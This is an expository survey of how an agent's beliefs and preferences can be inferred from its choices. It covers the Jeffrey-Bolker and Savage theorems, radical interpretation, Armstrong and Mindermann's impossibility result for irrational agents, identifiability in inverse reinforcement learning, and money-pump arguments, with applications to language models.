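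The theorem's uniqueness result also depends on the decision rule. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that one can transform an agent's probabilities and still get the same preferences by changing the rule that combines them with utilities. One transformation replaces each probability p with 9p + 1, so that 0.3 becomes 3.7. An agent with these degrees of belief would choose exactly as an ordinary agent does if its rule undid the change. Savage's theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that agents maximise expected utility with ordinary probabilities.

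### The theorem of Jeffrey and Bolker

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in 1965 that does without constant acts. An agent in this theory ranks propositions, meaning claims that could be true or false, by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is. If X and Y can't both be true, then

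u(X or Y) = [P(X)u(X) + P(Y)u(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's ranking of propositions meets certain conditions, some probability function and some utility function fit it. The main condition on preferences, which follows from the theory's formula, is that "X or Y" must rank somewhere between X and Y. The theorem also assumes that the agent can divide any proposition it doesn't rule out into more specific ones, without end. Even when these conditions hold, many pairs of functions usually fit the ranking equally well.

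To see why, set the utility of a certain truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", to 0. Given one pair P and u that fits, we can construct another:

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + k u(X)) and u′(X) = u(X)/(1 + k u(X)).

Here k is any number that keeps 1 + k u(X) positive for every proposition X. The new utilities rank the propositions in the same order as the old ones, and the product of probability and utility is unchanged. The averaging formula therefore still holds, and we can't determine from the agent's preferences between propositions which pair of probabilities and utilities is its own.

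Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, illustrate the consequence with two sentences. On one interpretation of an agent called Karla, the first sentence has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. On another interpretation the two probabilities are reversed. The formula shows what the utilities must be like for this to happen. Suppose the sentences are "the picnic will be cancelled" and "the picnic will go ahead", with utilities of −2 and 3. Setting k to 1/6 gives:

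| | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, first interpretation | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Cancelled, second interpretation | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| Goes ahead, first interpretation | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Goes ahead, second interpretation | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

Karla's preferences are the same in both cases, so they don't reveal which outcome she expects. Some reversal like this is unavoidable whenever more than one pair of beliefs and desires fits an agent's preferences. *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) cites a proof that two probability functions over infinitely many propositions must be identical if they rank all the propositions in the same order.

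The reversals have limits. If the best and worst outcomes Karla can imagine have utilities of 10 and −10, k must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and her credence that the picnic will be cancelled between 0.48 and 0.72. If the utilities are 100 and −100, her credence must lie between 0.588 and 0.612. If utility has no upper or lower limit, k must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. The forum discussion *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions unbounded utility as one way to restore uniqueness. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find unbounded utility psychologically doubtful and see no reason why a creature should need limitless desires to have beliefs.

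The probability order of two equally desirable propositions can't be reversed, since the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number. This undercuts Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's broader claim that a reversal is possible for any two logically independent propositions, provided the agent doesn't regard them as almost certainly false or almost neutral in value. Their example compares "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. If Karla would be equally pleased by either, her preferences determine which she thinks more likely. The problem is real, but it affects fewer pairs of propositions than they suggest.

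### Radical interpretation

Some philosophers wanted to use these theorems for radical interpretation, a more ambitious project than measuring credences. Radical interpretation means working out what an agent believes, wants and means from physical facts and general principles alone. The imagined interpreter starts out knowing everything about the agent's movements, brain and surroundings, but nothing about its thoughts or language. If the interpreter could still reach the one correct answer, this would support the view that physical facts determine all the facts about the mind.

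Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together, and he took decision theory as a model. In the version that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reconstruct, the interpreter watches Karla choose which of two sentences she would rather have true, without knowing what either means. From the pattern of her choices, the interpreter identifies which of her words means "not both" and can then define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter next uses Jeffrey's theory to derive her credences, and so the sentences she takes to be true. Finally, following the principle of charity, the interpreter assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

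David Lewis, another American philosopher, published his own version in 1974. It requires the interpreter to assign beliefs and desires that give the agent good reason to do what it does. If an agent's arm goes up, raising it should have had at least as high an expected utility, given those beliefs and desires, as anything else the agent could have done.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume there is a fact about what Karla believes. On the purely behavioural reading of preference, the two interpretations of her attitude to the picnic would describe the same choices, and neither would be wrong. Davidson sometimes took a similar view, comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. That comparison suits a change in the unit of utility. But the two temperature scales always give the same answer about which of two days was warmer, whereas the two interpretations of Karla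 differ on which outcome she thinks is more likely.

### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem fails the radical interpreter in at least one of three ways:

- Underdetermination: the theorem leaves open several sets of beliefs that disagree even about what is more likely than what.
- Inapplicability: the theorem demands so much of preferences that no real agent comes close to satisfying it.
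- Inaccessibility: the theorem relies on facts that the interpreter couldn't learn from physical information.

Jeffrey's theory leaves an agent's beliefs underdetermined, and Davidson's version also leaves the meanings of her sentences underdetermined. Suppose Karla takes a sentence to be true when her credence in it is above roughly 0.5. She then accepts the first of the two sentences on one interpretation and the second on the other. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should translate the sentences she accepts so that they come out true, so the two interpretations lead to different translations.

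Savage's theorem removes the underdetermination by making stronger assumptions. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an agent would need preferences about impossible acts to have any beliefs or desires, and that nobody can set up a choice between acts that can't be performed. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough to get essentially the same result. But a constant act must have the same consequence in every state. If Karla thinks there is some chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone, the act would need to have the same consequence whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. The theorem also faces the problem of inaccessibility, because the theorist chooses the states and consequences, and Karla may not divide up the world in the same way.

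The philosopher James Joyce keeps Jeffrey's theory but adds a second input, a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in each. Together with the agent's preference ranking, it determines a single probability function. But Joyce doesn't derive the confidence ranking from preferences or anything else. An interpreter who knows only Karla's choices can't tell which such ranking she has, or whether she has one.

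Richard Bradley, another decision theorist, instead adds conditionals to the things the agent ranks. Someone might prefer to learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine than to learn that if dinner is beef there will be beer. Preferences like this are enough to make the probabilities unique, but they are difficult to observe. An experimenter can offer a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but can't provide a conditional as an outcome. Davidson's interpreter could offer Karla the two sentences, but would first have to know which of her words means "if". The method that identifies "and" and "or" doesn't work for "if", because the truth of Bradley's conditionals doesn't depend only on the truth of their parts.

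Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not claim that no future theory could succeed, but they are pessimistic. The theory's conditions must be weak enough for every creature with beliefs to satisfy, however irrational, and conditions that weak reveal only the products of credence and utility. To separate credence from utility, a theory must assume more about the agent or use richer evidence.

### Constraints on what an agent could believe and want

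Elliott (2023) replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis's theory never needed such a theorem. An agent can choose exactly as Jeffrey's theory predicts without satisfying every axiom of the theorem, since some axioms, such as the one requiring infinitely many propositions, are needed only for the proof. Lewis also didn't expect preferences alone to determine beliefs and desires, and relied on two other kinds of principle.

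Principles of fit connect mental states to their typical causes and effects. An intention to raise one's hand should normally make the hand go up, and an experience of seeing something round should normally result from something round. Principles of humanity limit what an agent can believe and want. They count against interpreting someone as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud, even if that interpretation fits everything the person does.

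Elliott acknowledges the underdetermination, and the 2021 paper gives an example in which no amount of evidence about behaviour would remove it. Three possible worlds differ only in ways that never affect what the agent senses or does. One interpretation gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both, the total credence is 0.6 and the average value, weighted by credence, is 7. The two interpretations therefore predict the same choices now, and the same choices after anything the agent might see or hear. Only a judgement that one set of attitudes is more reasonable can decide between them.

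Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this appeal to reasonableness. They argue that to know what it would be reasonable for Karla to believe, the interpreter must already know how she understood her evidence and what she believed before she had it. Elliott answers that experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all constrain one another, and that the interpreter solves for them all at once, like simultaneous equations, rather than in order. This deals with the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that there is only one solution. Lewis conjectured that at most one interpretation could satisfy his principles perfectly, but he offered no proof.

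The philosopher J. R. G. Williams relies on reasonableness even more heavily. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places Williams in the tradition of Davidson and Lewis, which assigns people the mental states that best make sense of what they do. For Williams, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational, which means responding well to reasons as well as being consistent. This counts against bizarre interpretations that fit the agent's behaviour. In one example Williams invented, an agent cares about nothing outside a small bubble around itself and thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside it. Williams discusses a related worry about "twisted" interpretations of a person's concepts in *Reply to critics*. Hattiangadi has argued elsewhere that even this demanding standard leaves an agent's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

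Constraints of this kind are harder to justify for an AI system. Lewis's principles describe what is typical of an agent's kind, and a human being can be compared with billions of others. Elliott assumes that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. An observer who rules out an interpretation of a language model because no sane person would have the desires it describes is assuming that the model's desires resemble a person's, but whether they do may be what the observer set out to discover.

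### When a shorter menu changes the agent's beliefs

All of this assumes that the observer can infer preferences from choices. Elliott argues that this step can fail too, because an agent may learn something from a change in its options. Suppose a cyclist sees another rider approaching in the same lane. The cyclist prefers changing lanes to carrying on and letting the other rider move, and prefers carrying on to stopping. The usual way to check the second preference is to remove the option of changing lanes and see what the cyclist does.

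But a cyclist who finds they can't change lanes may suspect that the other rider can't either, and so stop. An observer would conclude that the cyclist already preferred stopping to carrying on, when the missing option had changed the cyclist's beliefs. Elliott accepts that small changes to the available options may do little harm. But to build a complete ranking from pairwise choices, an observer has to imagine removing nearly all of an agent's options, which makes the inference riskier.

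An experimenter can reduce this risk by explaining why the options have changed, or by making clear that the choice of menu carries no information. With a language model, the explanation becomes part of the prompt, so the experimenter also needs to check that rewording it doesn't change the answer.

### What an estimate requires

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue against a reduction of the mind to physical facts, and say they are not criticizing decision theory itself. Someone who only wants a good estimate of an AI system's preferences can use information that the radical interpreter can't. An experimenter can assume that a language model understands English, describe the possible outcomes in the prompt, and state their probabilities. Some experiments also ask the model for its own probabilities. Inaccessibility is therefore much less of an obstacle. Inapplicability becomes a matter of degree,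 since an estimate can be useful even if the agent satisfies the axioms only roughly.

Choices still underdetermine an agent's beliefs and desires, because the experimenter separates the two by assumption. When Buchanan and Foster infer a model's aversion to risk, β, from its choices between investments, they assume that the model believes the returns stated in the prompt. On their menu with returns of 5 and 12 per cent, a model with β = 0.015 picks the riskier investment if it believes those figures, but the safer one if it expects only 60 per cent of each stated return. In the second case, an observer who assumed that the model believed the prompt would mistake its distrust for a stronger aversion to risk.

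Varying either beliefs or values while holding the other fixed would help separate them. In an appendix to the 2021 paper, Elliott considers what happens when the same beliefs combine with different values. The two interpretations of the three worlds both gave an average value of 7. Combining the first set of credences with the second set of values gives 6, while the opposite combination gives 4.5, so the two sets of credences can now be distinguished. An experimenter could try this on the scan system by giving it a new scoring rule for its mistakes. The result would be informative only if the new rule changed the system's values but not its credences. Even then, some rival interpretations would remain. Credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with values of 9, 6 and 3 reverse the order of the original numbers, and Elliott shows that recombining beliefs and values can't distinguish such rearrangements.

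How much it matters to separate beliefs from preferences depends on the purpose of the estimate. The product of the scan system's odds and its cost ratio may be enough to predict whether it will flag the next patient. But if it flags too many healthy people, its developers need to know why. More accurate data could correct an overestimate of the chance of disease, but would not fix excessive weight on avoiding missed cases.

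## Can the preferences of an irrational agent be recovered?

The methods described so far assume that an agent mostly does what makes sense given its beliefs and desires, but people often don't. Someone may smoke every day while wanting to quit, and an observer who treats each cigarette as a considered choice will get that person's preferences wrong. If an agent may reason badly in unknown ways, the observer has to work out both what it wants and what mistakes it makes.

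Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes the agent's false beliefs, biases and mistakes. Together, the two parts produce a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

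### The agent that always goes left

Suppose an agent faces two doors and always takes the left one. At least three explanations fit:

- It wants to go left and plans well.
- It wants to go right and plans perversely, so that it always does what it wants least.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Suppose the agent prefers the left door, prefers the right door or is indifferent. A planner assigns a door to each of these three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible planners. Whatever the agent wants, exactly four of the eight send it left. If the observer considers all eight equally likely, they learn nothing about what the agent wants from seeing it go left.

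For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Suppose an experimenter varies which door an apple is behind and finds that the agent always goes to the apple. The agent isn't attached to a particular door, but it may still hate apples and plan perversely, or follow the rule "go to the apple" without wanting anything.

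This matters to any helper who has to choose on the agent's behalf. If the better door is worth 1 and the worse door −1, picking the worse door loses the agent 2 points. Tossing a coin loses it 1 point on average, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss without some assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

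### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose the simplest. A perverse planner seems contrived, so one might expect this criterion to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits can't do much better than list them.

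If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program, no planner and reward function that fit an agent's behaviour are much simpler than the pair in which the agent wants nothing and follows its policy as a fixed rule. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Another short instruction turns a program for the policy into a program for the fixed-rule pair. If the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits and each instruction takes 100, every fitting pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the fixed-rule pair needs at most 1,000,100.

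The fixed rule can be short, without listing every move. For a chess program that searches well with the goal of winning, the rule could be "play whatever move a program that searches well with the goal of winning would play". This rule is about as short as the true explanation because it contains that explanation and adds little to it.

The perverse pair, in which the agent wants the exact opposite, is also about as simple as the original, because reversing both the reward function and how the planner uses it takes two short instructions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone, because the degenerate pairs make one of the two trivial.

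The result depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the correct pair could have a name one character long, but the observer would need to know the correct pair to choose that language. Explanations that are "about as simple" can also differ in length by some number of bits. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of 100 bits would be decisive, and the argument doesn't show that the gap would favour the correct pair.

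Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for human beings, simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. A plausible account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person. The conjecture is less convincing for an AI system built around a simple search procedure, where the correct pair may be as simple as any other.

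### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

One approach is to specify how the agent goes wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes agents abandon their own plans. In its model, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money is worth only $55 to it now. Thirty days earlier, the same agent planned to wait for the $110, because it then valued the $100 at $3.23 and the $110 at $3.44.

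Evans and colleagues simulated an agent that walks through a small town looking for a meal. In three episodes it eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. An observer who allows only for random error would infer that it prefers donuts. Their program also allows for agents that set out for the café but give in to temptation when they pass the donut shop, and it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. When the agent takes a long route to the café, the program's explanations besides random error are that the agent may be avoiding temptation, or may have hoped to eat at a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

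When 120 people judged similar routes, they also rated temptation as the best explanation, which suggests that the program's inferences about people are much like those people make. But the program avoids the impossibility result only because it is limited to a short list of planners, none of which is perverse.

Inferred preferences can be badly wrong when the agent has a bias that the model leaves out. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with known biases and found that treating a systematically biased agent as merely noisy could give worse estimates than ignoring its behaviour. A model with the right type of bias but a slightly wrong strength still gave better estimates than the noisy model.

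When the observer had exactly the right model, a biased agent's preferences could be easier to infer than a rational one's. In one example, a rational driver merges into traffic the same way whether or not it likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if it likes speed and stays in its lane if it doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behavior reveals its preference. In a set of small random environments, Chan and colleagues found that every type of bias except one gave the same advantage at some strength.

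Computational rationality is a more ambitious version of this reply. It treats an agent as doing the best it can with limited computation, in the environments that shaped it. Many apparent biases would then be sensible shortcuts, and the theory would predict which ones an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. An AI system's computing limits are easier to measure than a person's, but the approach would have to assume that the system wants what its training rewarded, and whether it does is often what the observer is trying to find out.

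### Assuming that mistakes are small or random

An observer can also leave the type of mistake open and assume only that the agent is fairly competent. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network learned both how the agents planned and what the rewards were from the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

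When the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner, the result averaged 86 per cent of the maximum, compared with 3 per cent without that training. Yet for one simulated agent, which planned perfectly, the network without the initial training correctly predicted 72 per cent of the agent's moves in new grids, while the other predicted 64 per cent. Choosing between the two networks by their predictions for this agent would have meant choosing the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

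Random mistakes are easier to deal with than systematic ones because they average out over many choices, which the logit model relies on. If a smoker who wants to quit gives in every day, more days of observation only make the observer more confident that the smoker wants to smoke.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the assumption of randomness with a limit on how much reward each agent loses through its mistakes. Suppose the rewards behind the two doors are at least 0 and add up to 1, and we know that an agent loses at most 0.2 by always going left. The right door then can't be worth more than 0.6. Each additional agent with the same goals but different mistakes adds another limit, which may rule out more reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that observing sufficiently varied agents can reveal which policy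 would be best, even if none of them follows it.

But the observer needs to know these limits in advance, and it is hard to see how to measure what an agent loses through its mistakes without knowing what it wants. A reward function that assigns everything the same value also satisfies every limit, so this test doesn't rule out an agent that wants nothing either. Kim and colleagues need additional conditions to exclude it.

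Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some normative assumption is unavoidable, meaning an assumption about what the agent wants, or how well it reasons, that observing its behaviour could never establish. People often agree about one another's desires and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. As with Lewis's principles, it is much less clear that these assumptions suit a language model.

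Another option is to start with tasks where the observer already knows what the agent wants. In a second experiment by Shah and colleagues, the network learned the planner from tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards on other tasks, which raised the average to about 90 per cent. Developers can create such cases by training a model towards a chosen goal, as Buchanan and Foster did with risk aversion. They would still have to assume that a model with unknown goals makes the same kinds of mistakes as the trained one.

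### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly can't always recover the reward function. This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour over many steps. Suppose an agent can either take 6 points now or follow a two-step route. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value. The table gives three reward functions for the route and the route's total value under each, at this discount factor and two others.

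| Reward for setting out | Reward for arriving | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 900 | −990 | 9 | 405 | −0.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the route is worth 9 under all three reward functions, so the agent always prefers it to the 6 points by the same margin. The observer can't tell whether the agent wants to arrive or just enjoys setting out. The other two reward functions differ from the first by potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and a larger deduction for leaving it, so that the two cancel after discounting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, for a standard noisy planner, potential shaping is the only ambiguity in rewards that depend on the situation and the action.

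Another ambiguity arises if rewards can also depend on how an action turns out. An agent that buys a ticket with a 50% chance of a prize may value the prize at 10, or it may value the ticket at 5 whether or not it wins.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for two standard noisy planners these ambiguities are harmless as long as the setting stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order. We can learn less from a perfect planner, because its behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

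The differences matter when conditions change. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that values only arriving would take the 6 points, while one that enjoys setting out would still choose the route. If the chance of winning falls to one in ten, the ticket is worth 1 to an agent that values the prize but still 5 to one that values the ticket itself.

Watching the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments even when the observer can't identify them completely. But the observer must also assume the right planner, meaning the way the agent turns its preferences into choices, because an agent with reversed preferences that always chooses what it least prefers behaves exactly like a competent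 agent in every environment.

### When the planner model is slightly wrong

In practice, the observer's model of the planner will be approximately right at best. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. If the third reward function in the table is the true one, the observer will reject it, because at 0.91 the route is worth less than 6 points and the observer would expect the agent not to take it.

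Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard planner models. They measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, when the function ranks policies in the same order as the true one, to 1, when it reverses the order. Any mistake about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can produce an error as large as 0.5.

Other mistakes do less harm. An observer who assumes a noisy logit planner can misjudge the amount of noise and still rank policies correctly. The observer also identifies the best policy as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in each situation.

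These are worst-case results. The example needs two huge rewards that almost cancel out. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems, about small errors in recording the agent's behaviour, relies on agents that are almost indifferent. An agent that goes left 50.1 per cent of the time and one that goes left 49.9 per cent of the time have opposite preferences, but a slight recording error would make the observer confuse them. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out such faint preferences. Their theorems do not show how often a nearly correct model would mislead an observer about a typical agent.

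For agents that discount hyperbolically, even a perfect model of the bias may not be enough to recover their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and the agent wants to join and exercise. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. A naive agent therefore joins and never exercises, while one that foresees this doesn't join.

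They prove that, in nearly all environments where every episode ends within a fixed time, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in such an agent but would usually lead to a different best policy under ordinary discounting. An observer who knows exactly how the agent gives in to temptation may therefore still not know what it would do without temptation. This is compatible with the more encouraging findings of Chan and colleagues, because their observer only had to choose among 64 reward functions of a known form.

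### Agents whose code and training we can inspect

The impossibility result concerns behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out learning more from an agent's code. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want to win Bob's money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and call because his confidence has convinced her that his cards are stronger.

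Suppose Alice is a program. One version of her code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code would reveal which goal she has, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what its internal activity represents.

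Experimenters can also learn about an AI system's planner by assigning it goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals. An algorithm can use such an agent's policy to estimate the probabilities with which its actions lead to different outcomes. For goals made of n subgoals in sequence, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so goals four times as long halve it. An observer could use this method to recover something like the agent's beliefs about its environment, which are part of its planner, before investigating what it wants when nobody assigns it a goal. The method works only if the agent really pursues the goals it is given.

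Comparing a model before and after training provides a different kind of evidence. *IR³* (2026) does this for a language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is a constant. If a model chose the left door half the time before training and 80 per cent of the time afterwards, the odds of choosing left rose from 1 to 4, so the reward for left is higher by β ln 4, or about 1.39β. If it chose left 80 per cent of the time both before and after, the difference in reward is zero. The method would therefore not treat a bias towards the left that the model already had as something the training rewarded.

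The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can still explain the same change. *Learning from Failures* (2025) addresses the same problem and tries to narrow down the candidates by focusing on pairs of answers that an inferred reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

Even a perfect reconstruction would give the reward that shaped the model, which may not be what the model now wants. Training of this kind reinforces behaviour, so rewarding a model for going left can reinforce a desire to go left, a fixed rule of going left, or a desire to go right with a planner that acts against it. All three produce the same choice. Knowing how training works may make some of these more plausible than others, but judging that requires evidence beyond the rewarded behaviour.

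## Are completeness, transitivity and independence too much to require?

Most of these methods are designed to infer a utility function, which an agent has only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. For choices among lotteries, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means roughly that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble that risks it, however small the risk.

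People defend the axioms for different purposes. A philosopher may argue that rationality requires an axiom, a researcher may predict that capable AI systems will satisfy it, and an observer may assume it to interpret an agent's choices. An argument for one of these claims need not support the others. Even if rationality requires transitive preferences, an AI system may not have them. A prediction about very capable future systems is no reason to assume that a present chatbot satisfies the axiom. An observer may still get good estimates from an axiom that is only roughly true of the agent.

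### Money pumps and transitivity

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something worse than it could have kept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because the prestige outweighs the small difference in pay. But the academic prefers C to A, because the larger difference in pay outweighs the prestige. A corrupt dean lets the academic swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The academic ends up with the original contract and has lost $60.

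An academic who foresaw all this would stop after the first swap, knowing that B would only lead to paying for A. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The agent holds A, and an exploiter first offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent can reason backwards from the last offer, where it would accept C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, the agent prefers to pay it, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

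Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, replies that an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid the loss by judging the whole series of choices at once. Thoma considers the rule that an agent should never end up with an option if it prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything it likes less than that option. Keeping A for free is such an alternative to paying for A, so the agent must not pay. Following the rule will sometimes require the agent to refuse a trade it would accept if no other trades were on offer. Gustafsson rejects this on the principle that whether a choice is rational now depends only on what can still happen.

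If some agents follow Thoma's rule, their choices are harder to interpret. Such an agent may swap A for C when that is the only offer, but refuse the same swap when it is one of a series of offers. An observer who didn't know about the other offers would think the agent's preferences had changed.

### Preferential gaps

An agent may lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap between them. The standard way to tell which is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange may still have no preference when the apple comes with a cent.

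No utility function can represent a gap of this kind. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

There is a money pump for preferential gaps too. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and also none between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. If it starts with A, it can swap A for B and then B for A− without either swap going against its preferences. But it then has A− when it could have kept A. Gustafsson notes that this pump is not a reliable way to make money, because the agent could just as well stop at B.

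The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that such an agent can easily avoid this by never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. Having given up A for B, it won't accept A−. This policy doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−. Thornley shows that this holds for longer series of trades, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

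Gustafsson anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that once the agent holds B, A is no longer available, and letting it influence the next choice is like honouring a sunk cost. The mistake must therefore be the first swap, which risked A− without offering anything the agent prefers to A. But an agent that avoids such risks is open to a different pump. It starts with A and is offered A−, then A−− (worse again), then B, then B−, receiving each offer only if it has refused the earlier ones.

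- At the last offer the agent might take B− or keep A, since it prefers neither.
- At the third offer it therefore accepts B, because refusing could lead to B− and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B.
- At the second offer it might take A−− or hold out for B.
- At the first offer it therefore accepts A−, because refusing could lead to A−− and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A−.

So the agent pays for A when it could have kept it for free, and this time its principles require it to pay.

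Critics of the precaution object that the agent controls the danger at each step, since it can refuse all four offers. The precaution also seems to treat a gap as if it were a tie. If someone has no preference between an apple and a banana, a tiny risk of ending up with a bruised banana instead of the apple isn't a reason to prefer the good banana. The pump fails at the last step under Thornley's policy, because an agent that has refused B won't take B−. Refusing B then carries no risk, so the reasoning that led the agent to pay never starts.

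The dispute about rationality is over whether an agent may take past options into account when it chooses. To make a prediction about AI, we only need to know that a machine can keep a record of the options it has turned down, which is clearly possible.

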